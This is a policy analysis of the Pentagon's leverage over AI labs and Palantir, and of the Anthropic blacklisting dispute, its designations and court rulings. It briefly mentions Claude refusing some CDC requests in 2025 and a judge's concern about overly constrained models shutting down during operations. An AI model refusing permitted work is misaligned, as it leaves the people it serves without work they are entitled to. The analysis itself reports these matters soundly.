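Government-owned computing is the most expensive remedy. The Pentagon has requested $46 billion for it, which Congress has not funded. The new data centers would reduce the military's dependence on cloud companies, though it already has four large cloud suppliers, and could relieve the shortage of machines approved for secret data. They would still use chips from the same manufacturers, and they would run models that companies could withdraw or restrict, unless the military trained its own models or relied on open-weight ones.

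In-house expertise is much cheaper, and it addresses the layer where dependence is growing. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI systems, starting with the data. They accept that this will be inefficient at first, and they don't propose that the military stop buying commercial technology. The January strategy overlaps with their proposal more than the dispute suggests. It orders faster hiring of AI specialists, using special pay rules, and a separate memo turns an existing Pentagon analytics system into a War Data Platform that gives other software standard access to military data. Holland & Knight expects contractors to face growing pressure to let other companies connect to their systems directly.

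That pressure could make Maven replaceable, but only if the Pentagon applies it to Palantir. The Pentagon could test whether Maven is replaceable by having government engineers connect a competitor's targeting software to the data Maven uses, without Palantir's help, and measuring how long it takes. If it took a few weeks, the military could treat Maven as another replaceable part. If it took years, having eight model suppliers would offer little protection in a dispute with Palantir.

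## How much bargaining power does the Pentagon have as a customer?

The Pentagon buys too little from the frontier labs to have much power over them through money alone. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Anthropic now earns that much in about 26 hours. Palantir depends far more on the US government, which provided about 41 percent of its revenue at the end of 2025. Still, the labs have given the military more than its spending alone would explain, because military work helps them win other customers and each lab knows that a rival might accept terms it refuses.

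### When can a customer dictate terms?

A supplier will usually accept an unwelcome term if refusing would cost it more. Suppose the military pays a company $100 million a year, $40 million of it profit. If the company could replace half of that profit by selling to other buyers, losing the contract would cost it $20 million a year. If military work also brings it $30 million a year in profit from customers who trust the military's judgment, the total loss would be $50 million a year. The company should then accept any term that costs it less than that, counting the profit it would lose from customers who leave in protest.

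The Pentagon's bargaining power over an AI company depends on how much it buys, how easily the company could replace that business, and what the company gains from the sale besides money. The Pentagon can hold out for a contract term only if it is able and willing to switch to another supplier or do without one.

The Pentagon has strong bargaining power with weapons makers because it is the only buyer of missiles and aircraft carriers, according to *The rise of the military-technology complex* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But Lauren Dailey, who used to handle purchasing for the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, said in 2021 that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" there.

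This account leaves out principle, which can lead a company to refuse a profitable deal. It also leaves out the government's legal powers, which don't depend on how much it buys.

### The labs' military revenue

The table shows what share of each company's revenue the $200 million ceiling would be if the Pentagon paid all of it in one year. Albon (2025) reported the ceiling in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

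| Company and period | Revenue, as a yearly rate | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July to September 2025 | $5.6 billion | 3.6% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $14 billion | 1.4% |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $68 billion | 0.3% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | 1.5% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent), 2024 | $350 billion | 0.06% |

Two of the Anthropic figures are four times the quarterly revenue that Fortune reported in November 2026. The February figure and OpenAI's revenue come from Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, and Alphabet published its own revenue. OpenAI's revenue has probably grown since 2025, which would make its share smaller.

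The contract's maximum value stayed the same, but its size relative to Anthropic's revenue fell by a factor of twelve in a year. A customer loses influence over a fast-growing supplier unless the customer's orders grow as fast.

Actual payments are probably lower than the table assumes. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, which halves the yearly figure. Denford and colleagues also found that potential value was nearly thirteen times obligated value. At that ratio, $200 million in potential value would mean about $15 million in obligations, or 0.02 percent of Anthropic's current yearly revenue.

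The labs also sell to the military through Palantir, cloud companies and defense contractors. In March 2026, Anthropic's finance chief told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's revenue depended on Pentagon work alone, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Even $900 million would be only 1.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the third-quarter pace, but it would have been over 6 percent at February's pace.

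Dubach estimates, without giving a source, that the government accounts for 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue and 5 percent of OpenAI's. The Anthropic estimate comes to $280 million at February's pace, which fits the finance chief's statement. The OpenAI estimate is harder to check. It implies about $655 million of government sales in 2025, more than three times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract.

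Google's military revenue is not public, but it can't be a large share of Alphabet's revenue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked for nine AI companies in one fiscal year. Even if Google had received all of it, that would have been less than 2 percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue.

The Pentagon may have more influence over xAI than the $200 million suggests, because xAI's owner, SpaceX, also launches military satellites, and a dispute over xAI could put that work at risk. Albon noted that President Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Elon Musk's companies when the two men quarreled in the summer of 2025.

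Based on the shares in the table, if accepting a Pentagon term drove away more than 0.3 percent of Anthropic's other sales, the company would lose more revenue than the contract could pay in a year. There is some evidence that customers react to military contracts. When OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, ChatGPT uninstalls jumped 295 percent from one day to the next, and Claude downloads rose 51 percent over the same weekend, according to Quartz. These figures cover a few days of app use, so they don't show how much revenue OpenAI lost, if any.

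Anthropic's business customers matter more to its revenue than the Pentagon does. The number spending at least $1 million a year has more than doubled since February, to over 1,000. The 500 or more new customers must together spend at least $500 million a year, two and a half times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract. Most of them probably came for the product, regardless of the dispute, but their spending still replaces the Pentagon's.

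### Why Palantir is more exposed

Palantir reported revenue of $1.407 billion for the last quarter of 2025, of which $570 million, or 41 percent, came from the US government. A generous estimate of the Pentagon's share of Anthropic's revenue is 1.3 percent. Palantir's $570 million includes sales to civilian agencies, and the results don't list the Pentagon's share separately.

The Pentagon's share is probably large, though public records are incomplete. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a Brennan Center count of at least $1.4 billion in Pentagon payments to Palantir since 2008. Palantir now earns that much from the US government in well under a year, so the count probably misses a lot, perhaps because the main public database leaves out "other transaction" agreements, deals made outside the normal purchasing rules. According to Dubach, the Army combined 75 of its software contracts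 with Palantir in July 2025 into one agreement with a ceiling of $10 billion. That is fifty times the ceiling of each lab's contract.

Palantir would also find the government harder to replace as a customer. It built its business selling to intelligence agencies and the military, and it first became profitable in 2022 because of a surge in military work. That record helps its commercial sales, so a break with the Pentagon could drive away private customers too. An AI lab that lost the Pentagon's business would still have a general-purpose product that millions of other customers want.

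But the Pentagon also depends on Palantir. It would have great difficulty replacing Maven, so a threat to drop the company would be hard to believe. Palantir has also fought its biggest customer in court. In 2016 it sued to win an Army contract, using a law that requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before building its own. The Pentagon therefore has the most bargaining power over Palantir on new work, where it could still choose a competitor.

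The Pentagon's advantage over Palantir is shrinking as the company finds other buyers. In the third quarter of 2026, Palantir's sales to American businesses passed its sales to the government for the first time (Dina, 2026, *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*). Its total revenue rose 96 percent from a year earlier to $2.3 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*).

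### What a small contract brings besides money

Permission to handle government secrets may be worth more to a lab than its first military contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit over its blacklisting, describes how Pentagon officials vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified cloud work. The $200 million agreement followed in July, and in August the GSA agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

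The July contract didn't necessarily lead to the August contract, because Anthropic had its approvals before both. But military vetting clearly helped Anthropic reach civilian buyers, and a competitor without those approvals would have to wait to get them. Staff also need clearances, which take an average of 243 days, according to Dubach.

Losing military sales can also hurt a company's other sales. After the government blacklisted Anthropic, more than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's finance chief said the company could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, several times the amount he said depended on Pentagon work alone.

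That estimate may be overstated, since Anthropic was asking a court to recognize the harm. The court suspended the measures on March 26, which limited the damage, and revenue kept growing quickly afterward. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus still warns investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, but a prospectus lists almost every possible risk. The loss Anthropic feared also came from a government order, so it is better evidence of how much an official punishment can hurt a company than of how much an ordinary military sale is worth.

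The nine AI companies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' analysis raised their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, they and their employees increased campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent. The growth suggests that the companies want military business. But $7.7 million is less than $1 million per company and 0.13 percent of the $5.8 billion earmarked for them, and spending that little on lobbying makes sense even for a company that doesn't need the Pentagon much.

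Lobbying can also weaken the Pentagon's bargaining power. Technology companies and their investors have long pressed it to use more "other transaction" agreements, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. That year's defense policy bill would also have reduced the cost data that contractors must disclose, according to Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*. With less of that data, the Pentagon would find it harder to tell whether a price is fair.

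The best commercial reason for a lab to take a small Pentagon contract is that it could lead to a large one. Since 2016 the Pentagon has been able to turn a successful prototype agreement into a production deal without another competition, so a lab with a $200 million prototype agreement has a head start. If one lab won a quarter of the $6.8 billion requested for fiscal 2027 to build AI into military equipment and office work, it would get $1.7 billion, or 2.5 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the current pace. That money would be worth having, but Anthropic could afford to turn it down.

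### Does military money redirect technology companies?

In an October 2026 review of Sharon Weinberger's *Valley of Death* for Reason, a libertarian magazine, Matthew Petti argues that military spending is moving technology companies away from consumers and back toward government contracts. The book quotes the venture capitalist Clayton Williams, who says that five years ago all the drone companies in his portfolio hoped to deliver packages for retailers such as Walmart. He says they are now "military-first" and get 90 percent of their revenue from the military.

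Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that investors used to avoid most start-ups that dealt closely with government because they considered politics and purchasing too unpredictable. But venture capital investment in defense technology grew from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025.

The account of the Pentagon's bargaining power fits the drone makers well, since they had few commercial customers and the military offered them many orders. The frontier labs have many commercial customers and relatively few military orders. In a remark that Petti himself quotes, an official told CNN that the chatbots at US Special Operations Command were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, the military is adapting to the labs' products more than the labs are adapting them to its needs.

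Dubach expects the labs to follow the drone makers anyway. He argues that companies losing money will come to value steady government contracts over customers who leave when a competitor releases a better model. To show the military's influence, he notes that its $13.4 billion request for fiscal 2026 was about as large as Anthropic's yearly revenue in February. But most of that request was for drones and other vehicles, and Anthropic has since earned more than $13.4 billion in a single quarter. His argument would be stronger if the labs' commercial growth stalled while military budgets kept rising.

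The labs have made real concessions to the military, however. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a separate version for national security users, and the monitoring on that version can't block requests. By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon's partners allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon provided about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Yet when it asked the company to drop the remaining restrictions, Anthropic agreed to remove most of them and refused to remove two, according to the district court.

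Competition among the labs helps explain this. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders in February that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect do whatever the government wanted. Some officials privately thought Anthropic was harder to replace than Hegseth suggested. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that they considered the company a big reason the United States was 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defense.

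Anthropic may also have made the concessions partly out of conviction, since it has publicly supported using AI to defend democracies. The concessions are therefore not proof of the Pentagon's bargaining power.

### Policy made by contract

The Pentagon now uses its contracts to set general rules for military AI. In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under such a term, a supplier can't forbid any use the law permits. Suppose a lab bans using its model to build profiles of citizens from data that brokers sell. If the law allows the military to buy and analyze that data, the lab would have to allow that use too.

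A standard clause also gives the Pentagon more bargaining power. If each lab negotiated separately, a popular one could ask for exceptions. Once the Pentagon has publicly committed to one rule, any exception would embarrass it, and a lab that refuses the clause knows its competitors have been offered the same terms.

The GSA has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies, which would require suppliers to give the government an irrevocable license to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Tech Policy Press' *AI and the dangerous fiction of all lawful use*. That would extend the rule to a much larger group of buyers and make it more costly for a lab to refuse.

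Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that "regulation by contract", her term for setting rules through deals between the government and one company, can't replace laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons. These deals bind only the parties who sign them, and the public often can't read them.

Her main concern is who interprets the terms. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon defines its limits by referring to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets first. OpenAI later added a limit on surveillance, under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign smuggler's contacts and the answer included profiles of a dozen Americans, the government could say that the ban doesn't apply because nobody intended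 to monitor them.

A company that disagrees with how the Pentagon uses its model has weak remedies. Under ordinary federal contracts, it usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. Under an "other transaction" agreement, it has only the remedies it negotiated. It could end the agreement, but by then the disputed use has already happened. If the military gets the model through another company's platform, the developer's own contract may not cover that use.

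Technical controls can stop a use before it happens, which contract terms can't. OpenAI says it keeps its models in the cloud and runs its own checks on how the military uses them. Tillipman says this may conflict with the "any lawful use" rule, since Hegseth also told officials in his memo to prefer models without such constraints. Anthropic asked for firmer wording but couldn't see or block what the military did with Claude. OpenAI's arrangement may therefore have offered more protection in practice, despite its softer terms, if its checks work as described.

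Defenders of contracts can argue that contracts set rules faster than any alternative. OpenAI changed its surveillance terms within three days, while Congress passed the Pentagon's main budget bill for fiscal 2026 four months late. Contracts can also set requirements for a particular model, such as a test it must pass before soldiers use it. They don't always favor the government, either. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a company can use an "other transaction" agreement to add restrictions because the two sides negotiate its terms.

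Contracts work well for rules that the supplier has to follow. If the Pentagon wants a lab to report errors or pass a security test, it can write that into the contract and withhold payment until the lab complies. Contracts work badly for rules that the government has to follow, because the Pentagon could turn to a competitor for most of what a lab could withhold. A limit on domestic surveillance shouldn't depend on which company supplies the model that year. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also wants lawmakers to act, according to its *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026).

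Because these contracts permit "any lawful use" of AI, if Congress banned a particular use, the ban would apply under all of them at once, and no lab would have to negotiate for it.

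## What can the government do to AI companies besides buying from them?

The government can ban a company's products from military systems, order it to serve the military first, restrict its exports, and speed up or delay its data centers. None of these powers depends on how much the Pentagon spends on AI. In March 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products from military systems after the company refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic says the ban cost it billions of dollars of business, but it did not accept the Pentagon's terms.

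| Power | Legal basis | Use on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain risk designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 and a 2018 procurement law | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Threatened against Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Export licenses | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Mainly affects chip makers |
| Permits, federal land and power | Many federal, state and local laws | Mostly offered as help |
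| Loans and shareholdings | Separate lending and investment programs | Best-known cases are in chips and minerals |

### Banning a supplier

Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a company as a supply-chain risk. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, grew out of Congress's worry in 2010 that a global computer industry had left military networks open to attack. It lets the defense secretary keep a company's products out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding troops. The law applies only if there is a risk that "an adversary" could sabotage or subvert the system. The secretary must also find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

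The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply-chain risk covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government may not have to show that a hostile power is involved. A company normally gets notice and a chance to respond before an agency excludes it, but the agency can act first if there is an urgent national security reason.

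If a contractor uses Claude to write code for a missile program and for an airline's booking system, a valid designation would force it to stop using Claude for the missile program but not for the booking system. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the older law doesn't let the secretary ban a company from other agencies or make contractors cut all ties with it. A designation also can't force a company to sell anything or change its product, though the prospect of one adds pressure to agree.

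The Pentagon had never designated an American company a supply chain risk before Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a note to government contractors from the law firm Mayer Brown.

### Ordering a company to sell

The Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept orders he considers necessary for national defense and to fill them before its other orders. A lab short of computing power might have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. Willful refusal is a crime, although the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

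The act is much better suited to ordering an existing product than to making a company retrain a model or drop its terms of use. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage limits are such terms, since it had always applied some limits to every customer, including the military. The government could reply that a limit on how a buyer uses a product is not a term of sale. Either argument would be new to the courts.

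President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. The 2018 renewal ran until September 30, 2025, so an order issued under them after that date is valid only if a later extension covers it.

### Exports, permits and loans

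The Commerce Department can require a license to send chips, software or technical data abroad, and it can impose the requirement on a single company by letter. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses, an arrangement unrelated to the Pentagon's purchases.

Frontier labs are less exposed to export controls than chip makers are. The controls have traditionally applied when a company sends a model's files abroad, but not when foreign customers use the model over the internet. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Labs that want data centers abroad still need chips licensed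 for export.

Building data centers in the United States takes permits and a lot of electricity. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to make federal land available, and that October the Air Force invited companies to lease land on five of its bases. Withholding this help could hurt a lab. If it expected to earn $10 billion a year from a new site, a six-month delay would cost it $5 billion in revenue, 25 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. But most data centers are on private land, where states, local governments and utilities make most of the decisions. A federal agency that held up a permit to punish a company for its views would also risk a lawsuit.

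The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital is authorized to lend up to $200 billion to companies in industries that matter to defense. That limit is more than four times the Pentagon's request for its own AI data centers, and over a quarter of what the four hyperscalers expect to invest in 2026. Congress has to provide only enough money to cover expected losses on the loans. If the Pentagon expected to lose 5 cents on each dollar it lent, $1 billion from Congress would support $20 billion of loans.

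The government can attach conditions to loans, but only companies that want the loans have to accept them. Labs and hyperscalers that can raise tens of billions of dollars from private investors have little reason to accept conditions they dislike. A smaller data center builder might accept them, especially if private lenders became nervous about lending to AI projects.

The government has also bought shares in companies. In 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel, and the Pentagon became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. The Intel stake came without a board seat, so it gives the government less control than its size suggests. Nationalization would give the government far more control, but no one in the Anthropic dispute proposed it.

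### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions.

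One was on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An official who may lawfully read one person's public posts could have a model read everyone's. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The other was on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement. The company objected to this mainly on technical grounds, because it believed Claude could not yet do it reliably and that mistakes could be grave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier if it wanted one.

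The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides how the military uses AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Congress and the president already set limits on surveillance and weapons, and a contract with Anthropic would add limits that no voter had approved. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes a more practical version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer argues that a supplier makes operations uncertain if it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on.

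Michael gave two examples in sworn statements. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Anthropic's technology in a military operation while talking to another contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

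Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, and the company could neither see what the military did with Claude nor stop it. If the military had broken the terms, Anthropic could only have sued or stopped supplying new models. The Pentagon is right that a commander shouldn't have to phone a supplier in the middle of a battle. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Amodei had offered to make easier, but a much weaker reason to punish the company as well.

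Contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, so the Pentagon couldn't remove it just by letting its own agreement with Anthropic end. It might have needed to tell those contractors to take Claude out. A contract clause could perhaps have done that, but nothing the Pentagon gave the court describes which milder measures it had considered.

### The threats and the designation

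Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", according to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute. Then he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to provide it without restrictions.

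These threats imply contradictory claims about Claude, because a product can hardly be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. But they made sense as bargaining, since either one would make it harder to refuse.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to do so, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

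Hegseth's order could have done the most damage. Amazon, which built a huge data center for Anthropic, is a Pentagon contractor. So are Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which own part of Anthropic or rent it computing power. If all four companies had obeyed the order, Anthropic might have been unable to run Claude for anyone, and the dispute would have threatened its whole business, not just the roughly 1 percent of revenue that came from the Pentagon.

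The order had little legal support. Just Security's *What Hegseth's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean* pointed out at the time that nothing showed the Pentagon had put it into effect. Civilian agencies still acted on Trump's post. The General Services Administration withdrew Claude from its government-wide AI service the same day, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. By the end of the following week, Treasury staff could no longer use Anthropic's models.

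Michael later set out the reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the company received a letter about the designation on March 4 but didn't get the written determination until March 19, after it had already sued.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown as the company insisted on limits beyond the law and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

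### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had used both supply-chain laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, and weighed that against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld that designation on September 25 by two votes to one.

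The government could have tried to keep the case out of court. Under the older law, when the Pentagon limits disclosure of its decision, no federal court may review actions taken "under such authority". Lawfare, a national security law publication, argued that Anthropic had several ways around this restriction, and both courts heard the company's claims.

Judge Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the older law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Courts give officials extra room to react to a contractor's speech when they act as a buyer, for instance by ending a contract, but her decision rests partly on her view that the blacklisting went well beyond what a buyer can do. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

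The evidence about sabotage did not help the government. Anthropic showed, without rebuttal, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. The government then dropped most of its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic not to change a future model's behavior before delivery.

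The appeals court's majority took that risk more seriously. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, Reuters reported. Anthropic's lack of a remote switch doesn't fully remove this risk, because a model can refuse a request without any action by the company. In 2025, Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not the one for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

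The courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals majority held that Anthropic was designated for refusing a contract term, not for its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Michael's memo mentions both the refusal and the speech, so each court could find support in it. Lin's explanation fits the timing better. The same two limits had applied for two years without any official calling Anthropic a risk, and Hegseth raised a designation only after newspapers had reported the dispute. The Pentagon may have meant its public threats partly as a warning to other companies, but the San Francisco court treated them as evidence against it.

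The rulings are easier to reconcile when each measure is taken separately:

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic | Blocked by Judge Lin |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked by Judge Lin |
| Designation under the older law | Struck down by Judge Lin |
| Designation under the 2018 act | Upheld on appeal; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

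The government told the appeals court that Lin's ruling doesn't affect the designation under the 2018 act because the two designations are separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The surviving designation bars anyone, including contractors, from putting Claude in the Pentagon's information systems. It doesn't stop Amazon from renting computing to Anthropic.

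That still leaves the Pentagon with broad power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account on a small news site, reports that the majority found the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's rehearing request, which argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad intent. Anthropic has an interest in that argument, but others share the worry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a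 dictionary for key terms even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full appeals court on October 13, and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose a rehearing. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling.

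### Did the pressure work?

The Pentagon's most direct aim was to make Anthropic drop its two limits, and the pressure failed to achieve it. By the time Anthropic lost the appeal in September, it had faced a presidential order, a formal designation and a threat of criminal consequences, but it still defended both limits.

The company's finances also held up. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was running at almost five times February's pace. It went public on November 19 and raised about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The prospectus had warned investors about the dispute. The amount raised was more than the Pentagon's entire AI request for fiscal 2027.

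The blacklisting may still have been expensive for Anthropic. The company feared that the full measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars of business. If the true figure for 2026 were $3 billion, that would equal about 16 days of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Growth would have completely hidden a loss of that size, though it would have been obvious at a company with flat sales.

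The government wanted Anthropic's products even while it was punishing the company. In April Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for cyber defense. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss collaborating on it, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it, according to news reports. About seven weeks earlier, Trump had written that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, but Lin had since suspended Trump's order.

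The effect on competitors is mixed. OpenAI and others quickly signed agreements with the Pentagon, so it clearly had suppliers willing to work on its terms. But within about three days of OpenAI's deal, the Pentagon agreed to add new limits on domestic surveillance to it, at about the time Hegseth was signing Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's softer wording left interpretation largely to the government. The Pentagon may have objected less to a limit on surveillance than to a supplier that publicly insisted on its own interpretation.

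People who think the government can coerce a company whose revenue it hardly affects can point to how widely Anthropic was harmed. A customer that provided about 1 percent of Anthropic's sales frightened more than a hundred of the company's business clients. Within days, civilian agencies had dropped Claude because of a social media post. An appeals court has since approved the narrowest version of the punishment, so the next defense secretary to threaten a supplier will have a precedent. Trade groups said in a brief to the San Francisco court that their members feared similar treatment.

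The opposite reading is that the attempt showed how little the government could change. The measure still in force keeps Claude out of military systems, which the Pentagon could have roughly achieved by buying from someone else. After 27 days, a judge suspended the broader measures, which extended to Anthropic's other customers and perhaps its computing.

The evidence on Anthropic fits the second reading better, because the government could hurt the company but couldn't make it comply. The first reading is at least as plausible for the rest of the industry, since a smaller lab might have given in at the February 24 meeting without anyone outside the room knowing. Threats look less effective than they are because the cases that become public are those in which a company refuses.

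There are other reasons one case can't settle the matter. Demand for AI was growing so fast that Anthropic could replace lost customers within weeks, which a company with a weaker product would have found harder. The courts intervened before most contractors had to choose between Anthropic and the military, so nobody knows whether Amazon would have obeyed Hegseth's order. Anthropic was also unusual in telling the Pentagon that giving up these limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. A company that cared less about the limits would have had less reason to resist.

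### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, while both lawsuits were under way, Trump turned the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic into general policy for suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It doesn't name Anthropic, but it blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

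Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade, or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through contract clauses "or other means".

This rule is hard to follow if taken literally. Any cloud company can switch off a server, and the military rents much of its computing. A contractual promise not to do so would reduce the risk but wouldn't remove the ability. The rule might also cause more trouble for OpenAI, which says it runs its own checks on military use, than it would have for Anthropic, which couldn't block anything. OpenAI can keep those checks if government approval excuses them. But the rule can also be read as allowing approval only for modifying a system, in which case a check that blocks a request would break the rule even if the Pentagon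 had agreed to it.

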